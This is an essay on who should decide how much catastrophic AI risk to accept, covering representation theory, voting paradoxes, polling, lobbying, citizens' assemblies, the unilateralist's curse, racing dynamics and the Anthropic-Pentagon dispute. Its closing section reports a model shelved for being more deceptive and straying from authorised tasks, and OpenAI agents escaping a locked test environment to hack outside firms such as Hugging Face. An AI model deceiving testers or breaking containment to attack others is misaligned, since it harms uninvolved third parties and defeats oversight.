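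Burke's view suits AI in one respect, because voters can't give instructions about a model that doesn't exist yet. But he conceded that if government were purely a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail over his. He thought government was a matter of reason. That is plausible for choosing safeguards, but deciding how much risk of death to accept for a given benefit depends much more on what people want. By Burke's reasoning, a senator should listen to her voters more closely about how much risk to accept than about how to test a model.

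Pitkin thought both sides were right. Representatives must act independently, but they can't be in serious and persistent conflict with the people they act for. A senator could therefore vote for an unpopular AI bill now and then, but she couldn't spend 20 years accepting risks that her constituents reject and still claim to represent them.

### Accomplices

The political theorist Eric Beerbohm argues in *In Our Name* (2012) that voters remain responsible for decisions they hand to representatives. Because a democratic government acts in its citizens' name, he thinks that they can be accomplices when it does wrong and that this strengthens their duty to take part in politics.

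On this view, citizens can't avoid responsibility by staying at home. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *In Our Name* explains that they can become accessories to injustice by failing to reform bad institutions or by choosing to remain ignorant. Beerbohm limits what they owe, though, because people have private obligations and representatives have their own part of the work. Citizens mostly have to think about what is right, and lawmakers have to apply their constituents' moral principles when they make policy. For example, a citizen might owe her senator a view on whether it is acceptable to risk everyone's lives for faster economic growth, but not a design for a licensing scheme.

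One objection is that a citizen controls too little to be an accomplice to her government's decision. A woman in Ohio might vote for the losing candidate and write letters against an AI model that the government later approves. If the model then kills thousands of people, blaming her seems absurd. Unlike a burglar's lookout, she can't easily walk away, because she could go to prison if she stopped paying taxes, and few people can easily emigrate. She also isn't responsible under List's test, which requires control over the choice.

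The objection shows that she isn't to blame for the deaths. But somebody who never asked what the government was doing is still at fault, because he could have asked, and he would be at fault even if the model had turned out to be harmless. Beerbohm's view is therefore more convincing as an account of what citizens should do than of whom to blame after a disaster. It applies much better to Americans than to people in China, who can't vote their leaders out.

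### Choosing, watching, objecting, replacing

Voters who delegate a decision can still choose and replace their representatives at elections, and between elections they can watch what their representatives do and object to it. Watching is hard in the US, where the administration won't publish the framework it uses to vet AI models. Objecting sometimes works. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that 97% of responses to a British consultation opposed the government's plan for AI companies' use of copyrighted work, and that the government later backed down. But artists already had unions and a shared grievance, whereas people worried about losing control of AI are much less organised.

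Voting representatives out is a weaker check on rare catastrophes than on ordinary failures, and it is no check after an extinction, because no voters would be left. If AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, a senator who ignored the danger would have a 94% chance of finishing a six-year term without one. Voters who judged her only by results would then think she had done well.

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge describes a "selection model" in which voters choose representatives who already want what they want, so they have less need to threaten them with punishment. Representatives still have to explain their decisions, and ideally voters can question them and get answers. This seems a better basis for delegating decisions about AI than relying on punishment. But it works only if voters consider AI when they choose representatives, and if those representatives know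 enough, are free to use their judgement, and act before it is too late.

### Did anyone vote on AI?

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of the US Congress by wide margins. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, mostly on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the news site Transformer, argues that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the result made strong AI legislation much more likely.

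A person who votes for cheaper electricity hasn't said what chance of extinction she would accept. Even if she has a firm view on that, her vote may not express it, because she has to choose between whole parties. Imagine five voters and two parties. The Orange party wants hardly any rules for AI, and the Green party wants strict ones. They also disagree about taxes and health care. Each voter supports the party she agrees with on most of the three issues.

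| Voter | Agrees on AI with | Agrees on taxes with | Agrees on health care with | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orange | Orange | Green | Orange |
| 2 | Orange | Green | Orange | Orange |
| 3 | Green | Orange | Orange | Orange |
| 4 | Green | Green | Green | Green |
| 5 | Green | Green | Green | Green |
| Majority | Green | Green | Green | Orange |

The Orange party wins although most voters disagree with it on every issue, including AI. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. It rarely happens in real elections, but a party can easily win with an unpopular AI policy if its supporters care more about taxes.

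Polls avoid this problem because they can measure opinion on AI separately. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant slower development. British opinion is similar. *UK Compass*, which combined a survey of 2,774 adults with focus groups, found overwhelming support for more active regulation and concluded that views on AI were increasingly affecting how people vote. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects, and one in five expected civil unrest.

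Politicians also want to know how much people care, and the Social Change Lab's British trial of March 2026 is more useful for this than a poll. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, the Lab said it wanted to find out why widespread worry about AI led to so little action. It planned to measure both what people said they would do and whether they took real action, such as signing a petition. In the trial, environmental damage did most to make people willing to act, with a score of 100, compared with 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction, which came last. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

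The top harm scored exactly 100, so these scores presumably compare the harms with one another, and a 14 doesn't mean that only 14% of people would act. The ranking also depends on what people are asked. AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern in the Contentious Politics of AI Network's summary of the Lab's research, so the harm that worries people most may not be the one that gets them to sign something. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Extinction again came last, in every demographic group.

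These preferences can change quickly, however. In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the messaging consultancy Engagious describes two rounds of focus groups it held. In the first, people dismissed warnings about future dangers as conjecture. Then the full extent of an incident at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, became public. For the second round, the consultants replaced quotations from AI executives with a simple account of the incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and the warnings no longer seemed implausible. Focus groups are small, and Engagious was looking for persuasive messages, but it would still be a mistake to treat the public's low interest in extinction as a considered decision to accept the risk.

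Voters have therefore given Congress a fairly clear mandate to regulate AI, but no mandate on how much catastrophic risk to allow. Burke would not have objected, because he thought voters should choose a representative and leave decisions to that person's judgement. But voters can't assess a candidate's judgement on catastrophic risk if the candidate has only ever talked about data centres.

### What do lawmakers know?

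Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians on AI risk for the campaign group ControlAI. She wrote in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that very few were up to date on AI. Most had no experience of it beyond occasionally using a chatbot. Members of Parliament typically have only a few staff, many of whom spend their days on constituents' problems, so their offices rarely have anyone with time to study AI.

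Representatives can learn about AI, though. With three full-time staff, ControlAI has persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to support AI safety measures publicly. This suggests that the main thing they lacked was someone to explain the subject. They may still not understand it well, since a busy politician may sign a statement after one good meeting. ControlAI also wants to prevent superintelligence, so a lawmaker who has heard only from ControlAI and OpenAI has heard from two interested parties and may be unable to tell which is right.

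The US Congress once had its own advisers for this purpose. The Office of Technology Assessment, founded in 1972, wrote hundreds of reports for members of both parties on subjects from nuclear war to genetic engineering. Congress stopped funding it in 1995 to save money. Representatives need experts who work for them, but like the Cambridge panel, they don't need to become experts themselves.

Some people in AI safety would rather keep persuading officials privately than involve the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports the debate over this approach. The commentator Anton Leicht thinks the movement's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run mass campaign could ruin both. Popular causes such as stopping data centres might also draw attention away from the risk of extinction. Alex McCoy of Humans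 First, an advocacy group, replies that Congress will pass something about AI anyway, and that the organised groups that take part will shape it.

Leicht may be right about what makes good policy. But when a few well-connected people tell lawmakers what the public would want if it understood the issue, nobody outside the meeting can check their claims. McCoy's approach has the advantage that representatives hear from their constituents, even if many of them mainly want to talk about their electricity bills.

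### Who else has their attention?

Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million, according to Transformer. It includes super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on American elections but can't give money to candidates. Divided among every seat in the 2026 midterms, $140 million would have come to about $300,000 each, but 20 races could have received $7 million each, enough to worry almost any candidate. A senator who sees a colleague targeted this way may become more careful about AI bills, even if nobody threatens her.

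The industry is divided, however. A rival group, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic and supports candidates of both parties who favour regulation. The industry's groups had more money, but Transformer's post-election analysis found that they did poorly in the midterms and that the pro-safety groups did well.

Evidence from other policy areas is mixed on whether elected representatives do what voters want. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared Americans' views on 1,779 policy questions with what the US government later did. They reported in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) that average citizens had almost no independent influence after accounting for the views of wealthy people and organised groups. But other political scientists using the same data found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the questions, and that when they disagreed,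 the rich got their way only slightly more than half the time. Lobbying probably matters most when an issue is technical and few voters are watching, as with the details of most AI bills.

A company that asks for regulation is harder to judge. In November Amodei proposed a law for frontier companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training, which no existing law clearly does. A company with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

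Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. If testing a model cost $20 million, a company with $20 billion in annual sales would spend 0.1% of that on the test, while a company with $40 million would spend half. So Sacks is describing a real danger, and Anthropic is one of the companies that could afford the tests.

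Other parts of the plan fit his charge less well. The waiting period would most hurt the company with the strongest model, and the government could use its power to block training by Anthropic, whose models it had already forced offline in June. Sacks could reply that a company that expects regulation anyway will want to write it. That would be a reason for lawmakers to be suspicious about who sets the thresholds and who gets exemptions, but not to reject the whole plan, because if they rejected every rule that an AI company supported, a company could block a rule by endorsing it.

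The woman with the key to the boiler room might likewise propose compulsory inspections, knowing that her laundry can afford them and the new one across the road can't. Her neighbours should ask whether inspections would make them safer, and perhaps whether a cheaper inspection would work as well. They can answer both questions without deciding whether she is sincere.

Politicians also have aims of their own. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon arose because an elected government wanted fewer limits on military use of AI than the company did.

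### Five years for a law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and ChatGPT appeared 19 months later. The Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. Much of that delay came from consultation, debate and compromise, which are also why people want elected representatives to decide.

Legislatures can move much faster in an emergency. In March 2020 the United States enacted a relief package worth about $2 trillion 16 days after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. But by then the emergency was obvious. With AI, lawmakers may have to act before an emergency is obvious, and if a company loses control of a powerful system, 16 days may be too long.

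Elected representatives can partly make up for the slowness of legislation by setting a rule in advance and giving someone else the power to apply it. Congress required drug companies to prove safety in 1938, which allowed FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey to block thalidomide in 1960 without waiting for a vote. Amodei's proposal would work similarly. Congress couldn't write a good law in a 90-day waiting period, but a regulator that already had the power to block a training run could decide in that time whether to do so. Representatives would still have made the most important choice, provided they told the regulator how much risk to allow.

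Any such law would need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Voters who want one sooner have very few options, because they have just had an election and the next presidential election is in 2028.

### The other 96 per cent

About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States and had no vote in its November election, although American companies lead in AI and the worst risks would reach them too. The public has even less control over decisions made in China, because neither foreigners nor Chinese citizens can remove the people who make them.

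Burke told the voters of Bristol that Parliament served "one nation, with one interest". In 1774, people in Massachusetts were complaining that the same Parliament taxed them without giving them a vote. Americans now elect representatives whose decisions about AI can affect people abroad who have no vote in American elections. An American senator who follows Burke should think about what is good for the whole country, but not necessarily about what is good for Kenyans.

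An elected representative might choose to consider people abroad even though they can't vote for her. Mansbridge calls it surrogate representation when lawmakers speak for people outside their own districts, and notes that lawmakers sometimes feel responsible to these people without being accountable to them. This is better than nothing, but people in Kenya, for example, can't do anything if she stops. In practice, people abroad have to rely mainly on their own governments to negotiate with hers.

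MIRI, the group behind November's video advertisement against superintelligence, had already published a draft agreement that governments might negotiate, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model. Since neither country trusts the other, inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners did with them. The agreement would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating easier, but people could still use existing AI.

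MIRI admits that the political will for this doesn't yet exist. Transformer also considers a treaty to pause the race unlikely, partly because of how much AI companies can spend to oppose it. If governments did adopt MIRI's plan, it would protect people in Kenya without necessarily giving them a say. They might well prefer that to having a say and no protection. But the US and Chinese governments would have the most influence over when the ban ended, and at that point their interests could differ sharply from everyone else's.

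The United Nations includes nearly every country. On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year is extremely fast for diplomats. The UN would also represent people very unequally. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Many member governments don't answer to voters at all.

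Smaller groups can agree more quickly, partly because they commit to less. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common limit on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign it, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

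Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, list ways to hold powerful organisations to account without elections. For example, courts can penalise them, funders can withhold money, and other organisations can criticise them or damage their reputation. The Paris Call depends almost entirely on criticism and damage to reputation. A company that breaks its promise may be embarrassed, which could matter if customers are watching, but nobody can force it to keep the promise. People outside the United States and China have almost no other control over the leading companies.

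### Could a citizens' assembly do better?

Citizens' assemblies are another way to represent people. Organisers choose members by lottery so that the assembly resembles the population, give them time and evidence, and ask for recommendations. Pitkin called representation by resemblance "descriptive". The British campaign group Pull the Plug, founded in early 2026, wants citizens' assemblies to help govern AI.

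An assembly chosen by lottery avoids several weaknesses of elected politicians. Its members consider only AI, so their views on it don't get mixed up with their views on taxes. They have months to learn about the subject and no election campaigns to fund. But members who resemble the public may still decide badly, and voters can't remove them. Pitkin recognised this tension.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a modest step in this direction. Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex, income and region, told the organisers what mattered most to them in making AI safe. They chose between pairs of statements on a website and could add their own. The final pool held 136 statements, 92 written by the organisers and 44 by participants.

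The five most popular statements all came from participants. The most popular was about making sure that people understand AI and don't rely too heavily on something they don't understand. The least popular was a proposal to get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild". When the organisers sorted the statements into 15 kinds of concern, oversight, understanding and governance ranked highest, ahead of every specific danger. Risks from advanced AI, such as systems taking over, ranked sixth. These Americans seem to have cared more about having somebody competent in charge than about any particular threat, which gives some support to leaving the details to representatives.

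But the organisers removed statements they couldn't act on, such as one that humanity "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL", because they wanted results that would help companies design tests. This meant that a participant who thought nobody should build AI couldn't get others to vote on that view. Goodin's version of the all-affected principle is meant to stop people from manipulating a vote by keeping options out of it, though nobody intended to do that here.

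OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant taking part in a discussion and responding to the results. It sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and met six of the participants. In its reply, it agreed that overreliance needed better testing and clearer explanation, then mostly listed things it was already doing. It didn't promise to change any decision about a model. Landemore advised a related OpenAI programme that funded ten teams to experiment with public input. She writes in Noema that the programme never came close to what the company's reach could have supported.

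Anthropic made more use of a similar exercise that year. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to collect principles from about 1,000 Americans, then trained a version of its model on them that was less biased in some areas than the standard one. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from outside experts and the model itself. A company can therefore decide not to consult the public again, even after a consultation that produced a good result.

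Meta's forum on generative AI, held later in 2023, was closer to a real assembly because the participants talked to one another. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab organised online small-group discussions for 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Afterwards, majorities in each country said that AI had had a positive effect. Majorities also thought it acceptable for chatbots to behave like people and remember earlier conversations, as long as users knew about it. These are sensible views on how a chatbot should treat its users, but nobody asked the participants whether Meta should build more powerful systems, or at what risk.

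Companies chose the question in each of these cases and were free to ignore the answer. Governments have sometimes given assemblies more influence. Ireland's parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly in 2016, which recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. Parliament debated the recommendation and called a referendum, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters chose to end the ban. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of the Citizens' Convention on Climate "without filter", but the government dropped or weakened many of them, and the convention's members later rated its response poorly.

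A worldwide assembly would be more difficult. If organisers picked 100 people at random from the whole world, about four would be American, and there would be roughly an even chance that none would be Kenyan. With 1,000 members, at least one would almost certainly be Kenyan, but it would be much harder for everyone to deliberate together. Landemore would therefore have national and local assemblies send their results to the global one. She would start with a quick online consultation, but AI models would summarise the answers and could distort them. She cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person surveyed.

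Landemore doesn't expect the result to be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. That kind of influence would be worthwhile, but AI risks may need a faster response. The Cambridge panel got results within months because the city had secured a pause before the panel started work and turned its advice into law afterwards. An assembly on AI would need a government to do both. Otherwise, companies would train new models while its members were still hearing evidence about an earlier one.

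## When may the people who build AI decide on their own?

No government has set up an assembly to make decisions about AI risks, and AI companies won't wait for one. For now they decide unilaterally, which means that one person or organisation decides alone although the results affect others. Some of these decisions are welcome, and hardly anyone would want a company to hold a public vote before scrapping a dangerous model. But a company can also release a dangerous model unilaterally, and it may do so with equally good intentions.

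### Ten careful developers

Suppose ten developers have built much the same AI system, and a release by any one of them would do more harm than good. They all want what is best for the world. Each tests the system separately and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them releases it.

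When any member of a group can act for all of them, the most optimistic member decides. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Similarly, when bidders at an auction have to guess what an oil field is worth, the bidder with the highest guess wins, and has probably guessed too high and paid too much.

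In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If *p* is the chance that the error makes a harmful action look good, the chance that at least one of *N* people acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The table sets *p* to the developers' 10% and also shows the chance that more than half of the *N* people would make the same mistake.

| Number of developers | Chance that at least one wrongly releases | Chance that a majority would wrongly vote to release |
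|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.01% |

Adding developers makes a vote safer and individual freedom to act more dangerous, even though nobody has become any less careful.

Real developers, like voters, don't judge independently. If all ten relied on the same flawed test, the chance of a wrongful release would fall to 10%, but all ten would release the system if the test misled them. Developers also have money at stake, which the model leaves out. If the hope of profit raised each developer's chance of a mistake to 20%, and they judged independently, the chance that at least one would release the system would be 89%.

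In 1859 many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two to hunt and reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. They multiplied and ruined huge areas of farmland, regardless of how many of his neighbours had decided against importing any.

### Asking the others first

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. The obvious one is for developers to share their evidence before anyone acts, since nine of them may have noticed a flaw that the tenth missed. But they may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes the evidence is dangerous to share. Competition law can also make rivals wary of making agreements with each other.

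A developer can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. If nine others could have released a similar system and haven't, the tenth should take that as a sign that it has overlooked something. A sensible bidder at an auction similarly bids less than her own estimate of the item's value. In one version of the model, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, two people should each act only if the estimated benefit is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* (a post on the forum LessWrong) likewise finds that people who learn from others' inaction suffer less from the curse. Founders of AI companies may not be the best people to rely on for this, since someone who starts a company to do what others won't may well mistake the others' restraint for timidity.

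The third remedy is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide what happens, or in the paper's words, to "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would cut the ten developers' risk from 65% to 10%, because only one person's mistake could then cause a release. More sensibly, developers could obey existing laws, hold a vote, or, if they can't, act only if they think a majority would agree. National laws don't fully solve the problem, because the country most optimistic about a technology may allow it when the others don't.

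A vote among developers would also be biased. People who think nobody should build superintelligence generally don't found companies to build it, so they wouldn't get a vote. Bostrom and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that the vote might have to include people who chose not to develop the ability to act, or everyone the decision affects, but they leave the question open. For a risk of extinction, which falls on everyone, a vote that includes everyone seems right.

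### When one refusal is enough

The curse also applies when any one member of a group can block an action. For example, any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, so the most pessimistic of them can block one that would have done good.

A slowdown in AI development might fail in the same way. Suppose it would be a good idea, but only if all ten developers join, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. There is a 65% chance that at least one refuses and the plan collapses. If the slowdown could work with any eight developers, the chance of failure would be only 7%. Whoever designs such an agreement should therefore avoid giving every developer a veto, although two developers that carried on might be enough to cause the disaster the other eight were trying to prevent.

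Deferring to the group has drawbacks too. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with the clearance to read them presumably thought he shouldn't leak them, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has usually been beneficial, and notes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else.

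Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They also accept that people in the past may have been far too obedient, in which case the curse would have helped. That is a fair reason not to apply their principle to every scientist with an unpopular idea, but it is much less reassuring about AI, because one bad failure could outweigh any number of successes.

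Ellsberg's leak also gave other people more of a say. It gave voters and Congress information, and they still had to decide about the war. A developer who publishes a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that make it work, makes the decision for everyone, because nobody can recall the copies. Some leaks inform public debate but also release dangerous information that can't be recalled. In the late 1970s *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb works and published it so that the public could scrutinise nuclear policy, but any government that wanted a hydrogen bomb could read it too.

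### The physicists' calculation

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller first raised the worry that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere by getting hot enough to make the nitrogen in the air fuse. His colleague Hans Bethe soon found that this was extremely unlikely. The main reason, given in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946) by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is that burning nitrogen would lose energy as radiation faster than it produced it, so the fire would go out. Before the July 1945 test in New Mexico, Enrico Fermi, another Manhattan Project physicist, offered to take bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world or just New Mexico.

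Arthur Compton, who ran part of the project, wrote in his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956) that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the work if the calculated chance of that outcome had been higher than about three in a million. Bethe later denied that there had been any such chance. If Compton did set this limit, he was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people without consulting them.

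This is about the strongest case for letting a few experts decide alone. The physicists took the danger seriously, did the calculations, and were right. They also had a reason for secrecy while they thought Germany might get the bomb first. But Germany had surrendered two months before the test, and secrecy meant that few outsiders could check their work. Outside checks would have been worthwhile because even good physicists make mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release about as much energy as six million tons of TNT. The explosion was two and a half times as large because they had wrongly assumed that one kind of lithium would hardly react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

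AI developers are in a weaker position than the physicists because they have no equation for predicting when a system would escape control. Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI causes extinction within a decade at more than 10%, which is over 30,000 times Compton's reported limit. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Hubinger's covers a whole industry over ten years and Compton's covers one explosion, but a fair comparison seems unlikely to make the AI companies look cautious.

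### "If I don't build it, someone worse will"

The physicists feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, and AI companies make a similar argument about their rivals. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for safety-focused developers to be at the frontier.

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who can't find work and is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will work harder at it. Williams thought George could reasonably refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. But anyone who cares about the victims should at least ask whether George would slow the research down by taking the job.

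Suppose a rival company will build a powerful system with a 10% chance of catastrophe. A more careful company could build one with a 6% chance, and whichever finishes first will dominate. If the careful company joins the race, wins half the time and doesn't change how its rival behaves, the overall risk falls to 8%. But the rival may hurry once it has a competitor. If hurrying raises the rival's risk to 15%, the overall risk becomes 10.5%, which is worse than if the careful company had stayed out. Joining reduces the overall risk only if the rival's risk stays below 14%, and that threshold is lower if the careful company also cuts corners.

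The argument therefore excuses a company only if a rival would build the system about as soon, would be more dangerous, and wouldn't speed up much in response. The company also has to behave better than its rival when doing so costs money. Most companies that use the argument judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. If five companies each enter the race because each believes it is the safest, at least four of them are wrong. As with the unilateralist's curse, the argument will tend to persuade companies that overrate themselves.

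When everyone accepts the argument, they create the race each was supposedly worried about. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two companies can wait or race. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if both wait, 8% if one races, and 15% if both do. Each company values winning the whole market at 20 points, winning half at 10, and losing it at zero, then subtracts one point for each percentage point of risk.

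| One company's score | Its rival waits | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 − 8 = −8 |
| It races | 20 − 8 = 12 | 10 − 15 = −5 |

Racing scores higher whatever the rival does, so both race and get −5, when they could both have had 8 if both had waited. But the result depends on how much they fear a catastrophe. If they take off two points for every percentage point of risk, waiting scores higher whether the rival waits (6 against 4) or races (−16 against −20), and there is no dilemma. A company that says competition forces it to race may be right about its rivals, but its choice also depends on how much weight it gives to everyone else's lives.

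### Can a company refuse the Pentagon?

In the most public dispute of 2026 over a company deciding alone, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. US defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began insisting in late 2025 that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

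On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had intended for saboteurs, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours later.

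Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Anderson Cooper had put much the same complaint to Dario Amodei on television. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This argument has some merit, because generals need to know before an operation whether the software will carry out their instructions. A Pentagon official also claimed that Anthropic had wanted commanders to telephone it for permission to make exceptions.

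Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do for surveillance. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

That offer matters, because refusing to take part in something is different from preventing it. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. By September, 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had left Anthropic, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Anthropic was more like a plumber who won't fit a boiler she thinks is dangerous when the residents can hire another plumber. If she were the only plumber within a hundred miles in January, her refusal would decide the matter for everyone, and it would be much more important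 that she was right.

Hegseth had labelled the company a risk under two different laws, so two courts heard the case.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | An early ruling for Anthropic |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Left the second label in place while the case continued |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims |
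| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the second label, 2–1 |

In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and hadn't first given the company a fair chance to respond. She found that Anthropic had no way to alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was using it. But she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

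In April, the Washington court had said it was weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing military technology during a war, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. In September, it ruled against Anthropic under a broader 2018 law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's motives might be noble but said that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It reasoned that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not an open refusal, and warned that the next supplier would have to agree to the government's terms or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply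 Label* (2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought the court probably would, because it had overturned several rulings of this kind since 2018. The case was still open in November.

The judges were interpreting laws about government purchasing, which don't settle who ought to decide how the military uses AI. Hegseth is right that a company shouldn't set military policy, and Congress would be a far better source of limits on surveillance than one supplier's contract. But a government's authority over its army doesn't entitle it to any particular company's help. If it can ruin a company for saying no, other companies will be less willing to hold back, including from much more dangerous things.

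### Locked up, but still dangerous

Companies sometimes refuse to release their own models. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model was reportedly more deceptive and worse at keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so a company with strong competitors could skip a flagship model for safety reasons and still release another within weeks.

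A company doesn't need the public's permission to hold a model back, but doing so removes less of the risk than it seems to. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face. OpenAI hadn't released the model, but the hack still affected people at Hugging Face, who hadn't agreed to take part in a test.

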